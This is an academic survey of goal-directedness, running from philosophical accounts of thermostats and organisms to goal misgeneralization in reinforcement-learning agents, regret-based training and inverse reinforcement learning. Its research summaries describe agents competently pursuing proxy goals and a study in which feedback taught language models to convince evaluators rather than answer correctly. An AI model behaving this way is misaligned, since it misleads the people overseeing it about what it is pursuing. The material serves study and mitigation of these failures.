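In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff called this kind of match between a response and its circumstances "directive correlation". One earlier variable, here the outdoor temperature, influences both the circumstances (the heat loss) and the response (the heater's output). As that variable changes over some range, the circumstances and the response both change, but together they always produce the same outcome. Pairing the response for one outdoor temperature with the circumstances for another generally produces a different outcome. For example, if the heater supplied 1,000 watts at −10°, the house would settle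 at 0°.

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel explained goal-directedness by how a system is organized. When a disturbance changes some parts of a goal-directed system, other parts change to compensate. For example, the blood of mammals stays about 90% water because the kidneys remove water faster when there is too much, and the muscles release it faster when there is too little. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives Nagel's two behavioural signs of such a system. It is plastic if it can reach the goal state by alternative paths or from different initial positions. It is persistent if, within limits, it can adjust to events that threaten to prevent it from reaching the goal.

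In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), the biologist Daniel McShea defines persistence as returning to a past trajectory after an error, and plasticity as finding the same trajectory from different starting points. He attributes both to a larger structure that contains and directs the moving entity. For a bacterium swimming towards food, this structure is the chemical gradient around the food.

These definitions sometimes classify the same behavior differently. Nagel counts the use of alternative paths to a goal as plasticity, but McShea's short definition mentions only different starting points. An animal in a Skinner box, a cage with a lever that delivers food, may press the lever with different paws. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* points out that the apparatus records only the presses, so the experimenter misses this evidence of a goal. Nagel also looks to the system's internal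 organization to explain goal-directed behavior, while McShea looks to the structure around the system.

### A common form

The three accounts share a simple form. An outcome G is a goal, relative to a set of starting states and a set of disturbances, if the system reaches G from every one of those states and under every one of those disturbances. Varying the disturbances tests persistence, and varying the starting states tests plasticity. For real systems, "every" has to mean "nearly every".

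In this form, G should be restricted to outcomes that the system would sometimes miss if its behaviour did not vary. Otherwise "some temperature" would count as a goal, since the house is always at some temperature. "Room at 20°" meets this requirement because, with the heater stuck at 2,000 watts, the house would be at 20° only when it was 0° outside.

The table shows where the house settles in four conditions. In the last one, someone has put a lamp beside the sensor, which warms the sensor to 3° above the rest of the room. (The lamp's effect on the room itself is small enough to ignore.)

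| Condition | Heater output | Room | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° outside | 1,000 W | 20° | 20° |
| 0° outside | 2,000 W | 20° | 20° |
| −10° outside | 3,000 W | 20° | 20° |
| 0° outside, lamp beside the sensor | 1,700 W | 17° | 20° |

We cannot distinguish "room at 20°" from "sensor at 20°" by varying the weather alone, because the two outcomes coincide in the first three rows and would still coincide however many winters we observed. With the lamp, only "sensor at 20°" still holds, so that environment separates them.

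A different disturbance eliminates that outcome too. If the sensor ages and reads 2° too low, the thermostat will heat both the room and the sensor to 22°, and only the reading will stay at 20°. New disturbances can remove outcomes from the list but never add any, since a goal has to hold in every case. The reading, which is inside the device, stays on the list longest. It is closer to the behavioural objective than the room's temperature, which is the objective the owner intended.

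### Marbles and pendulums

A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push, and a pendulum slowed by friction behaves in much the same way. Nagel admitted that if such systems counted as goal-directed, nearly every process would, and the concept would be superfluous.

He therefore required the variables that control the system to be independent, so that any value of one can occur, within limits, at the same time as any value of the others. The heater could supply 1,000 watts on a warm day or a cold one, and only the thermostat links its output to the weather. The marble's position and the restoring force on it are not independent, because gravity and the shape of the bowl fix the force at each position.

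Bedau argues that no reading of this requirement draws the line in the right place:

- If any two independent variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the air temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity.
- If there must be two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet qualifies.
- If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the kidneys and muscles no longer qualify, because each responds only to the blood.
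- If the disturbance and the response must be independent, working regulators fail, because their responses match the disturbances.

Nagel's last version ignores any match that the system itself brings about. His example is the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If someone disconnects it, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. Bedau replies that if someone smashes the bowl, pushing the marble no longer produces a restoring force either. The reply is strong because the bowl's shape is as much a part of the system's structure as the governor's linkage. Suppes (2012) also reports, in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, that Nagel required only that no known law of nature connect the variables, and accepted that this made the test relative to the state of knowledge.

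Another response is to treat the marble as a weak case of goal-directedness. A ridge halfway down the bowl stops the marble for good, while a woodpecker can fly around a branch that blocks its way to a grub, so the marble reaches its end state under a much smaller set of disturbances. Bedau would reject this too, because he thinks no amount of complexity turns a pendulum into a goal-directed system. He proposes that the marble's movements lack value. If an animal's organ of balance worked like a marble in a bowl, the marble's movements would benefit the animal and would be part of a goal-directed system.

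Value may help decide whether a system has goals, but it is less useful for finding out which goal a system has. A robot that drives to stray lamps benefits nobody, but its engineers still need to know that it pursues lamps. Bedau also objects that if persistence and plasticity were enough, a defective system would have the wrong goal. Engineers who study a robot's behavioural objective would accept that result, because they are trying to detect wrong goals.

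### Missing objects and constant failure

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the problem of the missing goal object. People have searched for the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail, which do not exist. Lee and McShea (2020) explain in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* that these searches are a problem for theories based on negative feedback, such as the one Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed in 1943. In those theories, signals from the goal correct the system's course, but a missing object sends no signals.

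The common form can handle an object that is missing only from the current environment. If a robot wanders through a building without docks, an observer can find out whether it is looking for a dock by moving it to a building that has them. This does not work for a search for the Holy Grail, because no available environment contains it.

Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, describes the related problem of goal-failure. If the heater in the example can supply at most 1,000 watts, it runs at full power whenever it is colder than 10° outside, and the room settles at 10° above the outdoor temperature. An observer with only winter data would conclude that the heater's goal was to keep the room 10° warmer than the air outside. Data from a day at 15° would correct this, because the heater would then supply only 500 watts and the room would settle at 20° instead of 25°. To identify the goal of a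 system that often fails, an observer therefore needs data from conditions in which it can succeed.

If a system fails in all conditions, its goal cannot be inferred from the outcomes it reaches. Garson describes a reply by the philosophers Edward Manier and Frederick Adams, who hold that an internal representation of the goal state makes a system goal-directed, whether or not the system reaches that state. In a thermostat, the dial setting might be this representation. But the reply needs an account of what makes something a representation. Many such accounts rely on biological function, which some philosophers define by its contribution to a goal, so the explanation could become circular.

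### Several outcomes at once

Scheffler also pointed out that the same behaviour can be plastic with respect to several outcomes. The thermostat holds the sensor at 20°, but it also keeps the pipes from freezing, even with the lamp in place. In general, if an outcome passes the test, so does every less specific outcome that it guarantees.

Choosing the most specific outcome that passes would exclude the pipes, but it would include every side effect that always occurs, such as a click from the heater's switch. Further interventions can help in both cases. If someone muffles the switch, the thermostat does nothing to restore the click. If someone wraps the pipes in an electric heating cable, the pipes can no longer freeze, but the heater keeps warming the room. This is evidence against unfrozen pipes as the goal, though the common form alone would keep that outcome on the list because the pipes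 still don't freeze.

Some systems may really have more than one goal. Garson accepts that any system may, and that a complex system can contain a hierarchy of goal-directed systems. The philosopher Christopher Boorse, for example, places an organism's survival and reproduction at the top of such a hierarchy. Regulating the water in the blood would then be both one system's goal and a means to the goals of a larger system.

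### What the observer chooses

The common form gives a verdict only after an observer has chosen the disturbances, the outcomes to consider, and how finely to describe them.

An observer who varies only the weather finds that the thermostat keeps the room at 20°, but one who also varies the lamp finds that it does not. If the disturbances include a power cut, no interesting outcome persists. The limits on the set of disturbances therefore matter as much as its variety. Nagel's definition of persistence includes the phrase "within limits" but does not specify those limits.

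The level of detail is sometimes called the coarse-graining. A simple thermostat that switches the heater on at 19° and off at 21° keeps the sensor within one degree of 20°, but never holds it at exactly 20°. If the description is so fine that only exactly 20° counts as the target, the thermostat has no goal. If it is so coarse that anything between 0° and 40° counts, the thermostat has the same goal as one set to 25°.

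The list of outcomes also limits the result. An observer who switches on the lamp but never thinks of the sensor will conclude that the thermostat has failed.

In a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel observes that people before Newton regarded even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. He leaves open whether observers with different perspectives and assumptions would often classify the same system differently.

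Bedau argues against the stronger view that a persistent and plastic system is goal-directed only if someone is interested in its end state. He objects that goals would then depend on the existence of humans, that undiscovered organisms would have none, and that caring about a marble would give it a goal. These objections do not apply to the common form, because once the disturbances and outcomes are fixed, whether the thermostat passes is a fact about the thermostat, even if nobody tests it.

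Garson likewise rejects the claim that observers stipulate a system's goal. He argues that the definition of a goal and some basic physiology are enough to show that keeping the blood at 90% water is one. This seems right for the ordinary disturbances that physiologists study. But the thermostat's problem remains, because the body also has to detect the state of the blood through some mechanism, and a disturbance to that mechanism could make the detected state differ from the actual one.

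### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea propose a numerical measure for each property. They do not offer a cut-off above which a system counts as goal-directed. For persistence, they count how many of a system's moves bring it closer to the goal and correct for chance:

persistence = (g − R)/(1 − R).

Here g is the share of moves towards the goal, and R is the share expected from a system that moves at random. On an open line, R is ½, so a system that makes 60% of its moves towards the goal scores 0.2. If the boundaries leave only one possible move in three that leads towards the goal, R is ⅓ and the same 60% gives a score of 0.4. The score measures the system's tendency to move towards the goal from wherever it is, without reference to any particular disturbance.

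To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance, fit a straight line, and divide 1 by its slope to get a score. A system that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and scores 1. Nagel had asked only whether a system can reach the goal from different starting points. They measure efficiency instead, because even a random walk in one or two dimensions eventually reaches any given point if nothing stops it.

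They tried both measures on *E. coli* bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person using one finger to find a heat source under a metal plate. Both had to find their way by local signals.

| | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | About 0.04 over most of the channel | 0.71 or 0.50, depending on the goal line |
| Person (40 runs) | 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances | 0.18 |

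The bacteria's persistence corresponds to making good moves only about 52% of the time. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has at least two partly independent components. They warn against comparing the bacteria with the person because the tasks were so different.

The plasticity scores also depend on details of the method. The person could move only along grid lines, but Lee and McShea measured the starting distance in a straight line. Even a perfect searcher would therefore take ten steps to reach a goal about seven units away on the diagonal, and could score below 1. On average, the person felt the heat only within about four units of its source, and so searched without a signal for much of each path. For the bacteria, the analysis included only paths that reached the goal line while the camera was following them. Lee and McShea acknowledge that this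 favours short paths, though they doubt that it biases the slope.

Both measures require the observer to know where the goal is, so the observer cannot use them alone to discover it. An observer could calculate them for each candidate goal and compare the scores. In the robot's training rooms, "dock" and "lamp" would have identical scores, because every move towards a dock is also a move towards a lamp.

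A marble that creeps down the side of a bowl through thick oil would score 1, the highest possible score, on both measures, far more than the bacteria. Lee and McShea can accept this, because they mean the measures only for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. But the marble's scores fit poorly with McShea's own theory. In *Freedom and purpose in biology* (McShea 2016), persistence and plasticity arise when a system is partly free to wander and partly directed by a larger field, and the marble has almost no freedom to wander.

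In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. Flint applies this to the whole physical system, so a thermostat and the house together form one optimizing system, and the definition doesn't require deciding which part is the agent.

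The marble and its bowl also meet this definition. A satellite does not, because a small push moves it to a new orbit and nothing brings it back. Flint also distinguishes among the systems that qualify, for example by whether a small change would redirect the system to a different target. Turning the dial redirects the thermostat, while redirecting the marble takes a bowl of a different shape. This distinction is more useful than Nagel's independence requirement because an observer can test it directly, but it separates systems by degree and does not show which of two coextensive targets a system pursues.

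### Invariant outcomes and invariant relations

In invariant causal prediction (ICP), the relation between the causes and the label stays the same while the variables change, whereas with a goal, the outcome stays the same and the behaviour that leads to it has to vary. If it is always 0° outside, a heater that always supplies 2,000 watts keeps the house at 20°, but this is no evidence of a goal because the heater's behaviour never varies.

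A successful regulator can therefore prevent ICP from detecting causes. Both the outdoor temperature and the heater affect the room's temperature. But with the weather as the only disturbance, the room stays at 20°, so the empty set of predictors passes the invariance test and ICP returns no causes. The effects cancel because the thermostat is working, rather than through a coincidence between coefficients as in the earlier example.

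Switching the lamp on and off solves this problem as well. Suppose the researcher records a range of weather with the lamp off and again with it on. The room is at 20° in the first environment and 17° in the second, so the empty set fails. Neither the outdoor temperature nor the heater's output alone predicts the room's temperature in the same way in both environments, but the two together do, because the room is always one degree warmer than the outside for every 100 watts of heater output. ICP can then identify both causes.

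A researcher can also treat the system's behaviour as the label. Suppose a simpler thermostat switches the heater on whenever the sensor is below 20°. The relation between the switch and the sensor is the same with and without the lamp, but the relation between the switch and the room changes, because with the lamp the heater comes on only when the room is below 17°. The invariant relation shows that the thermostat responds to the sensor. This method also works when the heater is too weak to bring the sensor to 20° at any point in the winter, provided that the data include some warmer days on which the heater switches off.

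## When two goals coincide in training

An observer can find out what a thermostat regulates by putting a lamp beside its sensor. Engineers training a robot must also get it to acquire a particular goal. If two goals coincide throughout training, the robot receives full reward for pursuing either one. The network, the training algorithm and chance then determine which goal it pursues afterwards.

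In goal misgeneralization, an agent in a new environment stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one, whereas an agent that has lost its competence might just get stuck in a corner. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward in the new environment combined with behaviour that still looks directed at some goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal there, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do so. A robot that drives to stray lamps because its camera cannot detect a dock in the dark would meet only the first definition.

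In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the same agent shows both kinds of failure. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, usually by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, it followed the partner skilfully and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following the partner even though it could observe its negative rewards.

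### The early experiments

In CoinRun, a video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

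"Reach the end" could mean moving right or getting to the wall. To separate these, the group made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimate was highest at the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to it. A single training run had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin, moving right in the agent's actions and reaching the wall in the critic's estimates.

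In a second game, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest. Only chests give reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Unlike reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, collecting keys and opening chests did not coincide perfectly in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it received a reward.

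To tell a misdirected agent from a broken one, the group compared two explanations of an agent's path through a grid. For the first, that the agent is pursuing a goal, they averaged the path's probability over every square that could be the goal. For the second, that the agent is a "device" following fixed rules without pursuing a goal, they averaged it over such devices. A direct path to any square is likely under the first explanation, but a wandering path is not. The table shows the negative logarithm of each average, so a lower number means a more likely path.

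| Behaviour | Agents | Devices | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training maze | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after starting elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The misdirected agent counts as an agent as clearly as the successful one, and only its low reward shows that something is wrong. The method requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The method also cannot distinguish between goals that make the observed path equally likely.

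Shah and colleagues found that letting an agent run for longer than it did in training can be enough to expose a wrong goal. In their monster gridworld, apples give a reward of 1 and collisions with monsters give a reward of −1. Shields give no reward, but a shielded agent destroys any monster that hits it. They trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200. In the first 25 steps there are almost always monsters around, so "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" lead to much the same behaviour. Later, the agents have often destroyed every monster. Agents trained on 25 steps then kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples, while those trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. The agents trained on 25 steps still collected some apples, so their goal was only partly wrong.

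These experiments date from 2021 and 2022, and most used small networks trained from scratch on simple games. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples give little information about how common it is. The coin agent remains a standard illustration, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain the concept.

### How many environments separate the candidates

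Suppose an observer has a list of k candidate goals, and each environment gives one of two results, such as the robot approaching a spot or not. After m environments there are 2ᵐ possible patterns of results. The observer can identify the goal in every case only if each candidate produces a different pattern, so 2ᵐ must be at least k. The observer therefore needs at least log₂k environments, rounded up. Choosing each environment based on earlier results does not reduce this number in the worst case.

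The robot's training is consistent with four candidate goals: "dock", "lamp", "both" and "either". Separating them takes at least two more yes-or-no observations, since log₂4 = 2. Two are enough if one tests whether the robot goes to an unlit dock and the other tests whether it goes to a lamp away from the dock.

The observer can reach the minimum only if each environment splits the remaining candidates about evenly. If there are 16 candidates and each environment can confirm or rule out just one, the observer may need 15 environments instead of four. Environments with more than two possible results can reduce the number needed. For example, if each candidate goal is to reach a different object, the observer can put all 16 objects in one room and see which one the robot goes to.

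The number of candidate goals grows very quickly if a goal can be any Boolean function of n binary features, meaning any rule that assigns yes or no to each combination of them. There are 2ⁿ combinations and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) rules. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 2ⁿ, so the observer has to test every combination. If one combination is untested, two rules that differ only on that combination both remain candidates.

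With three features (dock, lamp and hum), training shows only two of the eight kinds of spot and leaves 64 of the 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each further kind of spot halves the number of rules left, so the observer needs to see all six missing kinds to narrow them to one. With ten features, there are 1,024 kinds of spot and about 10³⁰⁸ rules.

An observer who can assume that the goal has a simple form needs far fewer:

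| Assumption about the goal | Candidates left after training | Further kinds of spot needed |
|---|---|---|
| It depends on one feature being present | 3 | 2 |
| It requires every feature in some set | 7 | 3 |
| It can be any Boolean function | 64 | 6 |

In the first case, the observer can show the robot a dock with a lamp but no hum, and then a dock with neither. In the second, the observer need only remove one feature at a time from a complete spot and see whether the robot loses interest. Only the assumption makes fewer tests sufficient, and the same observations may not be enough to check it. A robot that wants "a dock, or else a lamp with a hum" would respond to the first three kinds of spot exactly as one that wants just a dock would. To tell them apart, the observer has to test the spot with only the dock removed.

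The count refers to kinds of spot and not to buildings, since one building could contain all eight kinds.

### The share of training that separates them

These counts assume that a single observation in a separating environment is enough to tell the goals apart. That is roughly true for an observer watching a competent robot. Training is different because it gradually adjusts the agent toward whatever raises its average reward, and a rare environment has little effect on that average.

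In CoinRun, goal misgeneralization fell sharply when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows that other tasks need a larger share of levels where the two goals differ, and explains why a small share can fail.

Suppose a robot gets a return of 1 for reaching the dock and 0 otherwise, and one in 1,000 training rooms has a stray lamp and a dark dock. A robot that follows lamps fails only in those rooms, so its average return is 0.999. Training that stops once the average return is within 0.001 of the best possible may well produce this robot, which would get a return of 0 in a warehouse where every lamp is stray.

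The paper's first theorem generalizes this. Let α be the share of separating levels in training and β the larger share after deployment, with returns between 0 and 1. In each separating level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy (the unintended goal) falls short of the best true return by more than C. In all other levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. If α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that

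- comes within ε of the best average return in training,
- pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment, and
- then falls short of the best true return by more than βC.

The policy has zero loss in ordinary levels and at most 1 in separating ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

### Training against the worst case

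The paper proposes minimizing the worst-case regret instead. Regret is the best possible return in a level minus the return the policy gets there. An adversary looks for training levels where the policy's regret is highest. The robot that follows lamps has a regret of 1 in the room with the stray lamp, however rare that room is. The adversary would therefore keep choosing such rooms until the robot stopped following lamps.

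According to the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best true return under any mixture of the levels. This follows because a policy that can see which level it is in could in principle act optimally in all of them, so the minimum is zero. The theorem has several conditions:

- There are finitely many levels, states and actions, and the policy observes the level. If it does not, the bound has to allow for the regret that no single policy can avoid.
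- The adversary finds the worst levels. If it finds only nearly the worst, the bound loosens in proportion.
- The levels met after deployment are among those the adversary can choose.
- The reward is correct in the separating levels.

Nobody has to know the proxy in advance, which is an advantage over domain randomization. But the same ε is a much stricter condition in the second theorem than in the first. An agent can come within 0.001 of the best average and still fail completely in one room in 1,000, whereas a worst-case regret of 0.001 requires near-perfect behaviour in every room. The second theorem describes a good target without showing that training can reach it.

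It is essential that the adversary select mazes for high regret rather than low return. Selecting for the lowest return favors mazes that nobody can solve, where the agent learns nothing. When the researchers tried this in one of their mazes, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable in most runs, and the agents did badly everywhere. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so selecting for high regret does not favor it.

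### Results at different shares

The researchers tested the idea on a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze, with α ranging from 0.001% to 10%, plus 0 and 100%. They compared a baseline, domain randomization, which draws levels in fixed proportions, with two adversaries. Prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them again. ACCEL also edits the stored levels to make similar ones. The researchers tested each adversary with two ways of measuring regret. One treats the highest return the agent has achieved in a level as the best possible return, while the other calculates the true maximum, which is feasible only in simple mazes.

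| Maze | Intended goal and proxy | Domain randomization | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese; top-left corner | Needs a share of about 10% | All succeed at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese; dish | Succeeds from about 1% | Succeed at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | Chests; keys | Needs a share of about 10% | Mixed, and one does worse than the baseline |

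ACCEL with the true maximum return was robust in all three mazes at every positive share tested, even one level in 100,000. With estimated regret, it did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. The separating levels there have few chests, so the agent rarely achieves a high return by chance. This makes the estimates of the best possible return and the regret too low, so the adversary passes over these levels.

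The adversaries also failed when the share of separating levels, α, was zero. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. When edits could also move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL succeeded even at α = 0, though the designers still had to make those features editable.

Longer training is only a partial substitute. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization gradually overcame the proxy at a share of 0.1% when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million. (A regret-based run of that length took about twice as much computing time, because the adversary needs extra trials to measure regret.)

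The share that training needs also depends on how the agent perceives the maze. The agent received the dish's position in six input channels and the cheese's in one, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers gave the dish a single channel too, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. A figure such as 2% or 10% therefore applies only to the task and network it was measured on.

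The levels that separate the two goals can also be too similar to the rest. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse on mazes with the cheese somewhere in a region around one corner. The mouse kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to learn to find it anywhere in the level.

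### Supplying the missing distinction

If training contains no separating environments, someone can still tell the agent which goal is right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this in *CoinRun* with an algorithm that formulates the competing goals itself. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right, then let it explore 50 levels where the coin was elsewhere, without any reward. The algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two possible reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the end and the other to getting the coin. A person could then pick the right one from a typical image of each, which provides one bit of information, the minimum needed to separate two candidates.

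After further training on the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent. An agent that kept moving right got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often on the way. A cautious version, which maximized the average of the two reward functions without asking anyone to choose between them, got it in 65.4%.

The single bit was enough only because the algorithm had already reduced all possible goals to two, one of which was correct. The algorithm also needed access to the new levels. It is proprietary to Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, so outside researchers cannot easily check how well it would work on other tasks.

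Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, replaced the person with a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. They paused a maze agent's training two thirds of the way through and gave GPT-4 Turbo some of the agent's paths. In 80% of queries, it identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 Turbo choose between the paths in each of 1,800 pairs, and trained a reward function on its choices. They resumed training in the original mazes with the new reward function.

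This improved performance in new mazes for seven sizes of the region that contained the cheese in training, with the largest improvement at size 4. It did not help at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, probably because the last stage of training took place in the original mazes. The language model had identified the distinction between cheese and corners, but a reward function that prefers cheese cannot change an agent's behaviour in mazes where the two always coincide.

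The model gave useful feedback even though it was bad at the task. It solved only 10% of mazes itself, but judged correctly in 77% of cases whether a path reached the cheese. That is a modest score, since half of the paths in the test reached it and guessing would give 50%.

### Language-model agents

Shah and colleagues also produced the failure in a language model without any reward training. They gave the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns. In every example, the model asked for the unknown values and then answered. Gopher handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked for the value of 6. All ten examples fit both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least once", which call for different behavior when an expression has no unknowns.

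More recent agents have been studied more in theory than in experiments. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. Like the first theorem on regret, this result shows that something can happen but not how often. The grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues comes closer to a behavioural test, but the useless key in it was at most a distraction, not a case of goal misgeneralization.

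It is also hard to tell whether a language model learned the wrong goal despite correct feedback or because the feedback rewarded that goal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The report treats this as a fault in the specified goal, because the evaluators rewarded wrong answers. If the evaluators had judged every training answer correctly and the model had still learned to convince them, the failure would have been goal misgeneralization.

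A question with a convincing wrong answer would separate the goal "be correct" from the goal "convince the evaluator". But the evaluator's feedback on such questions is likely to be wrong, which violates the condition that the reward be correct in the levels that separate the two goals. An adversary searching for high regret could not measure it reliably on these questions.

One possible remedy is a process reward model, which checks each step of an agent's work instead of only the result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can judge each step in isolation. That evidence does not show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long series of actions that may each look reasonable.

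## Inferring rewards from behaviour in several environments

An observer with a short list of candidate goals can look for environments that separate them, but in inverse reinforcement learning the observer has to recover an agent's whole reward function from its behaviour without such a list. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether watching a controller can reveal the cost function it minimizes. Economists have a similar interest because people change their habits when a government changes its policy, and predicting the new habits requires knowing what people want as well as what they used to do.

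The usual model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward function r and a discount factor γ below 1, so a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. In this section, two environments share their states, actions and reward function but differ in their transition probabilities or discount factor.

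Suppose first that the agent maximizes its reward. A reward function that is zero everywhere then explains any behaviour, because every action is equally good. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that no number of environments can rule this explanation out. Behaviour also cannot reveal the units of reward. If four states give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the agent acts exactly as it would with rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh regard these ambiguities as superficial, and set the first aside by assuming that the agent is not indifferent to everything. They focus on reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but different behaviour in another.

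### What one environment fixes

Cao and colleagues study an agent that maximizes reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of its policy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. Such an agent tries every action sometimes and chooses better actions more often. With zero reward, it would choose all actions equally often, so if it chooses some actions more often than others, its reward can't be zero everywhere.

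The link between reward and behaviour takes four steps:

1. Let V(s) be the highest total of discounted rewards and bonuses that the agent can expect from state s.
2. Action a in state s is then worth Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state.
3. The best policy chooses a with probability π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).
4. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

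An observer who watches for long enough can estimate the policy and the transition probabilities, but never sees V. Cao and colleagues prove that putting any function V into the formula gives a reward function for which the observed policy is optimal. With ten states and five actions, the reward function has 50 unknown values. The policy gives only 40 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining ten degrees of freedom are the values of V, one for each state.

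This also means every policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is optimal for some reward function. Behaviour in one environment therefore cannot even show whether the agent is maximizing a reward.

For example, suppose a robot is in a building with two rooms, A and B. At each step it tries either to stay or to move to the other room, and in both rooms it chooses each action half the time. The table gives two reward functions that explain this behaviour when γ = 0.5 and λ = 1.

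| | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second reward function | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Under the second function, being in B is worth 2 more than being in A, and the discount halves this advantage to 1. Moving from A gains the discounted advantage but gives 1 less immediate reward than staying, while moving from B loses it but gives 1 more. The robot is therefore indifferent between moving and staying in both rooms, as it would be with no reward at all.

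### What a second environment adds

In a second environment, the robot has the same reward function but a new policy and a new V. The formula must give the same r(s,a) in both environments, so setting the two versions equal gives one linear equation for each state-action pair. The unknowns are the two functions V.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for two environments with |S| states, these equations have 2|S| unknowns and determine the reward function up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank cannot reach 2|S|, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes behaviour. Cao and colleagues had found an equivalent condition that is harder to check. For three environments, the required rank is 3|S| − 1.

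Suppose the door between the rooms starts to jam, so that half of the robot's attempts to move fail. A robot with zero reward still chooses evenly. A robot with the second reward function now tries to move only 42% of the time in A, because each attempt carries the full penalty but often gains nothing, and 58% of the time in B. The matrix has rank 3, as the condition requires, so the two policies together determine all four rewards up to a constant. There are four equations for three quantities, so one equation is left as a check. If no reward function fits both environments, either the robot's reward changed or the robot was not maximizing reward in the assumed way.

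Observing an agent's policy under a second discount factor can also identify its rewards. Cao and colleagues simulated an agent with ten states and five actions. From its policy at γ = 0.95 alone, their procedure found reward functions that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy at γ = 0.25, the procedure recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

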